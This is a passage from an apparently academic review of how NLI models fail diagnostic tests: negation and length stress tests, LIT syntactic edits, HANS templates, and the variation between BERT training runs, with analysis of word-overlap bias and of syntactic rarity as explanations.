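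The negation test is the clearest example of error types revealing an unintended effect of a test. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, and Naik and colleagues found that false neutrals had increased but false contradictions had not. False contradictions had seemed likely because crowdworkers often contradict a premise by negating it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that this makes words like "no" and "never" strong signs of contradiction in SNLI and MNLI. Naik and colleagues inferred from the errors that the extra words in the test mattered more than the "not" among them.

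The scores on the two phrases support this. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered the six models' scores by between 9.9 and 27.0 points. Adding "and false is not true" instead lowered each score by a further 3.2 to 9.9 points. The further drop may not come from the "not", since the negation phrase is also one word longer and lowers overlap slightly more.

The length test is harder to explain because false neutrals rose there too, to 65.8% of the gated ensemble's errors, although the share of hypothesis words found in the premise had not fallen. A sentence encoder has to fit the whole premise into a fixed-length list of numbers, so twenty irrelevant words may have left less room for the rest. Consistent with this, BERT and RoBERTa, which process the two sentences together, lost only about 2.5 points on this test. If this explanation is right, the same type of error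 had different causes in two tests that used the same phrase.

### False entailments on antonyms and numbers

The antonym and number tests have high word overlap, and their errors tend in the opposite direction. Four of the five words in "I hate the Cinderella story" also occur in its premise. The right answer to every antonym pair is contradiction, so a model can go wrong only by answering neutral or entailment. On average, 86.4% of the errors were false entailments.

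The accuracies support the same conclusion. A model that had not learned antonyms and guessed at random would score about 33%. The gated ensemble scored 11.6%, so something was biasing it towards wrong answers, and 99.8% of its errors were false entailments. RiverCorners had the lowest share of false entailments (66.7%) and the highest accuracy (36.4%).

Overlap doesn't fully explain these errors, though. Naik and colleagues found that 89.8% of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong. The models seem to have learned many opposites one pair at a time. When a model hasn't learned that two words are opposites, high overlap can explain why it answers entailment instead of neutral, but the model still lacks knowledge it needs. A false entailment on this test can therefore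 reflect both overlap bias and missing ability.

The number test is built so that word overlap favours the wrong label. The cement hypothesis with "less than 750" follows from its premise and has an overlap of 12/15, or 0.80. Swapping the two sentences makes a neutral pair with a higher overlap of 12/13, or 0.92. The BiLSTM and the stacked encoder both mislabelled 4,337 of the 7,596 pairs, and 78.3% of these shared errors were false entailments.

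In most of the remaining errors, the models labelled an entailment containing "more than" or "less than" as a contradiction. Naik and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MNLI. If so, the models were relying on at least two cues in the number test, and the overall score of 21% to 31% would not have revealed either.

### Training on one phrase and testing on another

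If an odd phrase causes the errors, training on it might remove them. Naik and colleagues copied every training pair, added "and false is not true" to the copies, and retrained two models on the originals and copies. The BiLSTM's score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, almost as high as its score on unedited pairs. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", the retrained model scored 49.0%.

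The stacked encoder gained less. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 49.3% on the phrase it had trained on and was 49.9% on the new one, but it fell from 74.2% to 66.6% on unedited pairs.

The new phrase lowers overlap about as much as the old one, so the BiLSTM should have done well on both if it had learned to handle low overlap in general. It had probably learned to disregard one particular phrase. The same could be true of any recovery after such training, including the gains that *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) reported on the word overlap and negation tests with a small number of examples.

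The check gives less evidence about why the BiLSTM failed in the first place. If it failed because the sentence ending was unfamiliar, retraining made one ending familiar but not the other. If it failed because of word overlap, retraining may have taught it to ignore "false", "not" and "true" when comparing words, while still counting "green" and "red" as new. Both explanations predict a high score on the old phrase and a low score on the new one.

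### Later models make different errors

Aspillaga and colleagues found that models of the same generation can fail the same test in opposite ways. When the hypothesis ended in "and true is true", BERT and XLNet mostly turned entailments into neutrals, while RoBERTa mostly turned neutrals into entailments. The reported shares of these errors are 83% for BERT, 61% for XLNet and 89% for RoBERTa, apparently out of the answers that the phrase had made wrong. The models' scores alone would not reveal this difference, because all three lost between 18 and 26 points. Reverse overlap bias cannot explain RoBERTa's errors, because lower overlap should have made it answer entailment less often.

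Some newer models tend to predict entailment too often even on unedited pairs. In *FinNLI* (2025), a test built from financial texts, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 209 of 490 neutral pairs in one test set as entailments, but only 60 of 953 entailments as neutral. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports the same tendency in legal reasoning. If such a model gives many false entailments on an edited test, the edit may not have caused them, so its errors have to be compared with those it makes on the unedited pairs.

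Irrelevant phrases also lower accuracy less than they did in 2018. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) added sentences such as "True is not false" before logic questions given to seven prompted models. Average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%. However, the prompts included a warning that the text might contain irrelevant details, which makes this test easier than the one used on the 2017 models. The same models' accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points when a statement that the answer depended on was negated.

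In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a claim and three statements, only one of which was relevant to the claim. When they added or removed "did not" in one of the irrelevant statements, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 92.1%. However, the researchers chose these two models because they could do the task. Four of the seven models they tried scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events.

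### From the type of error to its cause

A pattern of errors can fit an explanation without confirming it. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, tested the suspicion that a model trained on SQuAD often failed because another name or number of the right kind in the passage distracted it. 192 errors fitted that description. When they replaced the distracting words with a meaningless symbol, the model got only 48% of those questions right. The model was also almost as accurate when such distractors were present (79%) as on all questions of that kind (80%), a comparison that cannot be made from the errors alone.

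The categories that Naik and colleagues assigned by hand to 100 errors may not identify what caused them. A wrong answer on a pair with high word overlap looks like an overlap error, but the model may get most similar pairs right. People also apply such categories differently. When Wu and colleagues gave several experts the same published description of an error type, the share of errors they assigned to it ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%.

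Large automatically generated tests reduce the problem of small samples, but many of their pairs come from the same rule, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT ten times with different random seeds, and its scores on the number test had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If the model had got each pair right or wrong independently, the standard deviation would have been about 0.3. The 4,337 shared errors on that test are therefore much weaker evidence than 4,337 unrelated errors would be.

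The great advantage of the tests with added phrases is that every edited pair has an unedited original. If a model answers the original correctly and the edited version wrongly, the added phrase caused the error. But the phrase has several properties, and the original lacks all of them, so this comparison can't show which one was responsible.

One of these is length. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. The link is weaker in MNLI, but a model could still have learned it. In the turbulent-history pair, adding "and true is true" lengthens the hypothesis from 7 tokens to 11, so the false neutrals could come from length as well as overlap.

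Aspillaga and colleagues repeated "and true is true" up to five times at the end of the hypothesis. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but adding more copies restored almost all of it. Five copies would lower the overlap of the turbulent-history pair to 4/27, or 0.15, and make the hypothesis nearly four times as long. If low overlap or length were the main problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Perhaps the repetition helps the model identify the phrase as noise. The 2017 models may have behaved differently, so overlap remains a reasonable explanation for them.

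Adding "and true is true" also makes the sentence strange. Such endings are presumably very rare in MNLI, so a model might answer neutral because it has hardly ever seen an entailed hypothesis of this form. A different phrase could help to separate this explanation from lower overlap. Adding "and a country is a country" to the same hypothesis would be just as odd and would also add no information, but it reuses words from the premise, so overlap would rise slightly, from 4/7 to 8/13. If a model still switched from entailment to neutral, lower overlap could not be the reason.

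## Testing whether unfamiliar sentence structures lower scores

An ending like "and true is true" is presumably rare in MNLI. Researchers can check by counting the structures in the training set, and can then test whether models score lower on the rarer ones. In the clearest test so far, models scored only a few points lower on rare structures when the correct answer stayed the same. Their scores fell far more on edits that changed the correct answer.

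### Counting structures in the training data

Researchers measure syntactic novelty with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of each sentence. They run it on the training data and the test set, then compare the share of sentences in each that contain a given structure.

Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, counted several structures in the part of MNLI that their parser could handle. About 46% of the sentences were in the present tense, 32% in the past and 2.95% in the future. Passives made up 7.27%, sentences with "may" 0.58%, and it-clefts 0.227%. An it-cleft, such as "It is Alice who is driving a car", singles out one part of a plainer sentence. Clefts are about 440 times as common in an all-cleft test as in training, compared with about 14 times for passives in an all-passive test.

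If the percentages apply to the roughly 165,000 sentences in the training pairs that LIT could edit, those sentences include about 370 clefts, 950 sentences with "may" and 12,000 passives. Even 370 examples may be enough to learn from, since RoBERTa did well on MNLI itself with a few hundred examples per label.

The result also depends on what researchers count. Williams and colleagues found a high share of modal verbs in MNLI, but this doesn't show how common "may" is, because they counted every modal verb in either sentence of a pair. Li and colleagues counted one modal in single sentences. Counting single sentences can also miss what is new about a pair. MNLI has plenty of past-tense sentences and some in the future tense, but Li and colleagues apparently found no pairs that combined the two tenses.

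A structure can also be rare in MNLI without being new to the model, because the ordinary text RoBERTa was pretrained on surely contains many clefts. Researchers often can't count structures in pretraining text. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which used NLI to test prompted models on unusual constructions, could not give exact frequencies because the models' training data was unavailable.

Counting how often a phrase occurs in training data is easier with small models trained on a known corpus. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that 219 of its 264 test phrases of the type "day by day" never occurred in one model's training data. The data could still have contained the same pattern many times with other nouns.

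### How LIT edits a sentence

Li and colleagues also built test sets for some of the structures they had counted. Their method, LIT, edits existing NLI sentences in four steps:

1. A parser analyses the sentence using the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists wrote by hand over more than twenty years. The result includes a representation of the meaning. For "Alice saw Bob", this is a past event of seeing, with Alice as the one who sees and Bob as the one she sees.
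2. LIT edits the representation. To make an it-cleft, it adds a special "be" element, links it to Alice and to the event of seeing, and makes it the main element of the sentence.
3. The same grammar then works in the other direction and generates the sentences it allows for the new meaning, such as "It is Alice who saw Bob".
4. GPT-2, an early language model, ranks these sentences by how predictable their wording is, and LIT keeps the best one.

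The grammar prevents most ungrammatical results, such as "Alice may will see Bob". It also lets LIT work on naturally occurring sentences, whereas many earlier methods had to fill in templates.

Li and colleagues set the new label by rule because LIT does not generate it. Putting both sentences into the passive, or turning both into clefts, leaves the label unchanged. Adding "may" to the premise makes the label neutral, because "Alice may be driving a car" leaves open whether she is driving. Putting one sentence in the future and the other in the past also makes it neutral, because what Alice did yesterday doesn't determine what she will do tomorrow.

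### Rare structures and changed answers

The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, trained on ordinary MNLI and tested on edited pairs from the matched development set. The original accuracy is the model's accuracy on the same pairs before editing.

| Edit | Share of MNLI sentences (%) | Correct label | Pairs | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences passive | 7.27 | Unchanged | 236 | 95.3 | 91.0 |
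| Both sentences it-clefts | 0.227 | Unchanged | about 1,000 | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| "May" in the premise | 0.58 | Neutral | about 1,000 | 90.9 | 15.1 |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | 2.95 (future) | Neutral | 221 | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 2.95 (future) | Neutral | 262 | 91.6 | 42.0 |

(The paper is inconsistent about which tense went into which sentence. The order here follows its table of examples.)

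Clefts are the rarest structure in the table, but they lowered RoBERTa's score by only 6.7 points. The future tense is 13 times as common, yet combining a future premise with a past hypothesis lowered the score by 87.8 points. Rarity also doesn't explain why RoBERTa did far better on one of the two tense edits than on the other. If MNLI contains neither combination of tenses, both are equally new.

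Li and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa failed on "may" and on mixed tenses because MNLI has so few examples of them, and did well on clefts because a cleft doesn't change the meaning. A model can ignore the words "It is" and "who" in a cleft and still get the right label, but it gets the wrong label if it ignores "may". On this account, RoBERTa lacked training pairs in which "may" or mixed tenses decide the answer.

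Two sizes of BERT and a smaller RoBERTa had similar results, losing about 5 points on clefts and 4 to 6 on passives. When Li and colleagues trained and tested all four models on SNLI, scores on clefts fell by only 0.4 to 1.9 points, although SNLI's photo captions presumably contain even fewer clefts than MNLI does.

Zgreabăn and colleagues cite this study for the view that changing sentence structure may make tests harder for models. The clefts and passives were a little harder, but the drops in score were much too small to explain drops of 20 or 30 points on other tests. The study's very low scores come from edits that changed the right answer.

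### Problems with the LIT results

Wrong labels can't explain LIT's low scores on label-changing edits. Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels on label-preserving edits and 76% on label-changing ones. The experts disagreed with some labels because the tense rule has exceptions. For example, "Alice died" does contradict "Alice will be eating". A model that always agreed with the experts would still score about 76% on the label-changing pairs, well above the actual scores of 5% to 42%.

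For clefts and passives, wrong labels could in principle account for the whole drop in scores, since the experts disagreed with 8% of the labels. The 8% is a rough figure because the 79% agreement over all 100 pairs implies that only about 19 of them had label-preserving edits. Some of the edited sentences are also awkward ("Piano is being played by Alice"), which may have lowered scores for reasons other than rarity. The wrong labels and awkward wording both suggest that the structures themselves lower scores even less than the table shows.

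Unfamiliar structures could lower scores more on other tests. LIT could edit only 21.0% of MNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs, and its grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences. The pairs it could edit seem to have been easy. RoBERTa scored 95.3% on the original versions of the pairs that LIT turned into passives, but 90.0% on the whole matched set. A passive in a long sentence from a government report might cause a larger drop. The passive test is also small, and its 4.3-point drop amounts to about ten pairs. However, the drop was similar (5.4 points) on 353 pairs from the mismatched set.

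Perhaps the biggest limitation is that LIT put the passive or the cleft into both sentences. The premise and hypothesis still had matching structures, so the model could compare only the parts that differed. In the gardener example, only the paraphrased hypothesis was passive. We can't tell from LIT's results how much that kind of mismatch lowers scores.

Editing both sentences also changes word overlap. "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice is playing piano" have an overlap of 2/4. Overlap rises to 5/7 when both are clefts, because they also share "it", "who" and a second "is", and to 4/6 when both are passives. The extra overlap could have raised accuracy on entailments and hidden some of the drop caused by the new structure, but Li and colleagues don't report accuracy by label.

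Some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity lowered scores slightly. Li and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data, including about 13,000 cleft pairs and 3,000 passive pairs, and retrained the models. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.8% on clefts but only from 91.0% to 91.9% on passives. The other three models also gained more on clefts. This would be expected if passives were already familiar to the models and clefts less so, but the larger number of added cleft pairs could also explain it.

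The retrained models did worse when a cleft was combined with a change of tense. RoBERTa now scored 99.1% on pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis, but 76.1% when Li and colleagues turned such pairs into clefts, a combination the models had not trained on. The smaller BERT fell from 99.6% to 46.7%. Passives lowered RoBERTa's score less, to 94.9%, though that set had only 59 pairs.

The models had trained on clefts and on changes of tense. But in "It is Alice who will be driving a car", the main verb is "is" and the future tense is in the clause after "who", so a model that had learned to compare main verbs would miss the future tense. An unfamiliar combination of familiar structures can therefore lower scores a lot when the model has to use the structure to find the answer.

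### Varying structure and vocabulary separately

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested the effect of structure by changing either the sentence structures or the words between training and testing. They used a BERT model trained on MNLI and two kinds of inference. In dative alternation, "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". In their numerical examples, if there are 3 apples on a table, it follows that there are "more than 2".

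Rozen and colleagues took suitable premises from MNLI and replaced at least four phrases in each with blanks. Crowdworkers filled each blank in six ways, keeping within one word of the original length, and a program combined their answers. Each template produced hundreds of premises with nearly the same structure but different words. For example, the premise "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their ..." entails that they "have promised to lend some of their land to Italy". It does not entail that they "have promised to lend Italy", and Rozen and colleagues label that hypothesis a contradiction.

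They sorted their 28 dative templates and 30 number templates by complexity. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, with the dative verb or number near the top of the parse tree. Complex ones had more than 25 words, with the verb or number deep in the tree.

Before any extra training, BERT scored 84.7% on MNLI, 50.8% on datives and 39.8% on numbers. Sentence complexity had almost no effect on the dative score, which was 52.6% for simple sentences and 50.5% for complex ones. It mattered more for numbers, where BERT scored 45.0% on simple sentences and 36.2% on complex ones. BERT got 99.9% of the dative entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. Rozen and colleagues attribute this gap to high word overlap, and in the example about Italy, every word of both hypotheses occurs in the premise.

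Rozen and colleagues then gave BERT extra training on each kind of inference. They tested the effect of structure by training the model at one level of complexity and testing it at another. They tested the effect of vocabulary by keeping the templates the same and changing the dative verb or the range of numbers.

| Inference | New level of complexity | New verb or number range |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | Worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones; no such problem in the other direction | Little change |
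| Numbers | Gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples | Below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

The two inferences gave opposite results. For numbers, Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to detect short patterns like "more than 5" and could ignore the rest of the sentence, which was the same in the premise and the hypothesis. Similarly, the model could ignore the unusual structure of LIT's clefts. For datives, BERT had to identify who was lending what to whom, which is harder in a long sentence with several clauses.

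In the 2019 talk slides *Fast Breaking and Slow Building of textual inference models*, Shwartz wrote that the dative inference generalises "only from complex to simple syntax". This is a little too strong, because the paper also found some generalisation from simple sentences to complex ones. The paper's complex sentences were much longer than its simple ones, so length could explain some of the difference. And with only nine or ten dative templates at each level, a few odd ones could have strongly affected the results.

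The number results show why it helps to change one thing at a time. After training on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT did badly on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. If the new test had also used more complex sentences, BERT's low scores could easily have looked like a problem with syntax.

### Low scores on very simple sentences

If difficult structures were the main reason for low scores, models should do well on very plain sentences. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, tested this with Simple Pair, a large set of sentences like "The apple is expensive" and "The professor saw the dog". They trained two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI or SNLI. All the models scored above 83.9% on the ordinary test sets, but below 28.3% on pairs of single simple sentences and below 35.4% on pairs whose premise joined two simple sentences.

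These scores are around or below chance, but every pair in Simple Pair is meant to be neutral. A model that always answered neutral would therefore score nearly perfectly without understanding anything, while one that tends to answer contradiction would score very badly. The models did tend to answer contradiction. For example, they labelled "The apple is expensive" as contradicting "The banana is expensive".

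This is the same labelling problem that lowered scores on SICK, and it may affect models trained on MNLI as well as SNLI. Luo and colleagues had five people label a sample of the pairs, and the majority label was most often neutral. But the models were trained on corpora with a different labelling convention, so their answers are weak evidence that they can't understand simple sentences.

To check this explanation, Luo and colleagues added the premise to the hypothesis, as in "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy". The models scored much higher on these hypotheses than on ones that described something unrelated, such as "The banana is sweet and the orange is juicy". They seem to have answered "neutral" more readily when part of the hypothesis clearly described the same situation as the premise.

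BERT and RoBERTa made a different kind of error on the pairs with joined premises. When the premise described an expensive apple and a sweet orange, they tended to answer entailment for "The apple is sweet". Luo and colleagues think the models couldn't tell which description belonged to which fruit. Overlap bias would produce the same error, since all four words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

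But word overlap can't explain all of these errors. With the premise "The apple is expensive and the orange is not sweet", the models tended to label "The orange is not expensive" a contradiction. Every word of that hypothesis is in the premise too, so a model that relied on overlap alone would have answered entailment. The models apparently applied "not" only to "sweet", as the premise does, but attached the descriptions to the wrong fruit.

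Unfamiliar structure is unlikely to explain these scores, because sentences like "The apple is expensive" are common in ordinary text and the models' errors have more specific explanations. A four-word premise may still be quite unusual in MNLI, where premises are much longer on average, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often such sentences occur in the training data. After Luo and colleagues added 6,000 similar examples with all three labels to the training data, the models scored close to 100%.

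### Rare constructions in newer tests

Some newer NLI tests focus on constructions whose meaning doesn't come only from their individual words. "She hammered the metal flat" is a resultative because the hammering made the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of parts but is a depictive, because the scholars were already alive when the emperor buried them.

Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each on examples they generated for eight constructions. They then used two hand-made tests from earlier work. The first tests whether a model understands these constructions, and the second whether it can tell apart constructions with the same structure but different meanings. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random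 guessing would give about 33% on the second test.

| Model | Understanding constructions, before | After training | Telling meanings apart, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |

Mackintosh and colleagues concluded that the models rely on surface cues and don't really understand the constructions. The second test suggests that something other than unfamiliar structure causes the errors, because the resultative and the depictive look alike. A model that interprets the form correctly in one sentence but not in another fails to identify which meaning applies.

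However, the training examples may have been poorly suited to teaching this. The eight constructions included the resultative but not the depictive, so the training could have encouraged the models to read depictives as resultatives. Many examples were also easy, because the correct hypothesis often nearly copied the premise and contradictions often replaced one word with its opposite. The gains on the first test could therefore come partly from practice at NLI in general, and there was no comparison with models trained on the same number of ordinary NLI pairs.

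Mackintosh and colleagues don't report how often the constructions occur in the models' earlier training data, so we can't tell whether rarity caused the low scores. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reviews work on rare constructions beyond NLI and describes the results as mixed. Even fairly small models learn the form of many rare constructions, but they often don't seem to learn the meaning. Making a construction's form more familiar to those models may not be enough to correct their answers.

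## Varying sentence structure while every hypothesis word stays in the premise

LIT's clefts and passives changed word overlap as well as sentence structure. In HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019, every word of every hypothesis also occurs in its premise, so overlap stays at 1 while the structure changes from one group of pairs to the next. If a model does better on one group than on another, a difference in overlap can't be the reason.

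This holds only for comparisons within HANS. Most MNLI pairs have much lower overlap, so a lower score on HANS than on MNLI could still come from overlap, structure or both.

### Three rules and thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around three simple rules that a model might learn from MNLI. Each rule often gives the right label but sometimes fails.

| Rule | The model answers entailment when | Rule gives the right label | Rule gives the wrong label |
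|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis words occur in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The artist and the student called the judge" / "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
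| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

Any pair that fits the constituent rule also fits the other two, and any pair that fits the subsequence rule also fits the lexical overlap rule. To keep the groups separate, McCoy and colleagues put each pair under the narrowest rule that fits it.

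Each rule has five templates for entailments and five for non-entailments. A program filled each template with different nouns and verbs to make 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. One template for the subsequence rule produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination. This excludes pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could get right just because books don't read.

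They also chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction the templates need. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could get this wrong if its training data only contained "believed" with a noun as its object. The frequency requirement makes unfamiliar verb uses a less likely cause of errors, but the sentences as a whole may still be unfamiliar.

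HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. If the judge helped the actor, it is unclear whether "The actor helped the judge" is neutral or a contradiction, but both count as non-entailment, so either answer is correct. The dispute over labelling conventions that lowered scores on SICK therefore doesn't arise here.

### Errors in one direction

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads the words of each sentence in order, and SPINN also receives a parse of each sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent. The entailment column shows the range over the three groups, and the last three columns show accuracy on non-entailments.

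| Model | MNLI | HANS entailments | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 97 to 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 to 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93 to 96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 to 99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered entailment to nearly everything in HANS, which gave it an average of about 55%, close to what guessing would score. Rajaee and colleagues' SNLI results showed that this bias is mostly confined to pairs with full overlap.

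People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% for similar workers on MNLI in another study. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before got 97% right. The 76% may slightly overstate crowd workers' accuracy, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of their 200 workers for failing at least one very easy control question.

Unlike the models, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels, getting 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead people. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. But across HANS as a whole, such difficulties did not bias people towards answering "entailment".

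### Odd sentences and ordinary ones

Unfamiliar syntax could still explain the models' errors. Hardly anyone would write "The lawyer by the actor ran", and "The senators paid in the office danced" makes sense only once the reader realises someone else paid the senators. A model that can't parse such a premise might match words instead and answer entailment. The unfamiliar structure would then be the underlying cause, even though the errors look like overlap bias.

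If unfamiliar syntax explained the low scores, BERT should do better on ordinary sentences. But it scored 0% on pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", which are very plain sentences. It did better on some stranger ones, scoring 25% on the template that includes "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

BERT scored 39% on a template with "and", where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". This score overstates BERT's ability, because it could barely distinguish these pairs from the corresponding entailments with "and". It answered "entailment" for 77% of the pairs where that was correct and 61% of the pairs where it wasn't.

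Conditional sentences allow a better comparison because two templates use the same kind of premise. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither "The doctor resigned" nor "The lawyer danced". BERT got about half of the examples right when the hypothesis repeated the "if" clause, and none when it repeated the main clause. If it couldn't interpret conditionals, it should have done equally badly on both. It seems to have learned that the "if" clause may be false, but not that the main clause may be.

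BERT also made one-sided errors on passives, which Joshi and colleagues suspected were unfamiliar to it. It got all the passive entailments right and all the non-entailments wrong. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", it accepted both that the managers helped the senators and that the senators helped the managers. But passives are fairly common in MNLI and caused only small drops in the LIT tests, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain these errors.

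Even the plain swaps are in one sense new to BERT, because pairs that break the overlap rule are rare in MNLI, although each sentence is ordinary. This doesn't really conflict with the overlap explanation, since the rarity of these pairs lets a model learn the rule.

McCoy and colleagues also doubted that BERT lacked the grammatical knowledge, because earlier work had found that the same version was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject apart from other nouns. They concluded that BERT had not learned from MNLI how to use this knowledge for inference. In support of this, BERT did very well on HANS after training on similar examples.

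### A hundred runs of the same training

The 0% on plain swaps comes from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

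The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten non-entailment templates, next to the score of the single model from the original HANS study.

| Premise / hypothesis | Original model | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
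| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw / The banker called the tourists | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
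| The managers near the scientist shouted / The scientist shouted | 6 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| The senators paid in the office danced / The senators paid in the office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor / The senators ran | 50 | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned / The doctors resigned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author / The athletes saw the author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

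The original model's 0% on swaps was partly bad luck, since another run of the same training got 66% right. Every run scored at least 93% on the lexical overlap entailments, so that run wasn't just answering non-entailment more often to everything. BERT can therefore learn from MNLI to reject most swaps, but whether it does depends heavily on chance. This makes the 0% poor evidence that BERT can't tell who did what to whom. The result for passives is much more reliable, because none of the 100 models scored above 4%.

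The averages also confirm that a sentence's oddness is a poor predictor of its score. The template with "the judge behind the manager" averages 41%, compared with 19% for plain swaps and 1% for passives. Ordinary sentences with "or" score as low as the very strange one about the senators in the office.

Word order seems to matter more. In the first four rows of the table, the hypothesis reorders the premise's words, and the averages run from 19% to 45%. In the passive row, the hypothesis is the premise without "were" and "by". In the last five rows, it is an unbroken piece of the premise. The averages for these six rows are at most 12%, except where the hypothesis is the clause after "unless", a word that could itself be a cue for non-entailment. This suggests that BERT is sensitive to word order but treats an unchanged order as a further sign of entailment. However, the templates weren't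 designed to test this, and they differ in other ways too.

Comparing two models on one run each is risky because scores can vary widely between runs. On the lexical overlap non-entailments, the standard deviation across the 100 runs was 12 points. If two models both vary this much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2), so a gap of 20 points could easily arise by chance. Averaging ten runs of each model would reduce that standard deviation to about 5 points. The problem hardly matters for MNLI itself, where all 100 scores lie within 1.2 points of each other.

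Other details of training matter as well. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of models gave the same answer to 88.3% of the HANS non-entailments when they shared a pretraining run and 81.9% when they didn't. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that BERT does significantly better on HANS after more than ten passes through the training data than after the usual three, although Rajaee and colleagues saw only a small gain from extra passes. A HANS score for BERT therefore depends on how the model was trained, and sometimes on chance differences between runs.

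### Misleading words in natural sentences

Models make errors like those on HANS, which has a small vocabulary and stiff sentences, on more natural text too. Before HANS, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, tested models on real captions. They took 971 SNLI premises and swapped the subject and object to make each hypothesis. Seven models trained on SNLI each labelled between 85% and 99.7% of these pairs as entailment. People did so for 2% of a sample of 100.

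A second test added an adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis. The models labelled between 55% and 99.9% of these pairs as entailment, whereas people labelled 10% that way.

To avoid editing sentences, they then looked for existing pairs in SNLI and MNLI whose words suggested the wrong label. They trained a simple classifier on the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence, and on which of these words occurred together across the two sentences. It had no information about word order. They kept the pairs for which it gave a wrong label a probability of at least 70%. In one of these pairs, someone is "not standing" in one sentence and "sitting" in the other. The words suggest a contradiction, but both phrases describe the same position.

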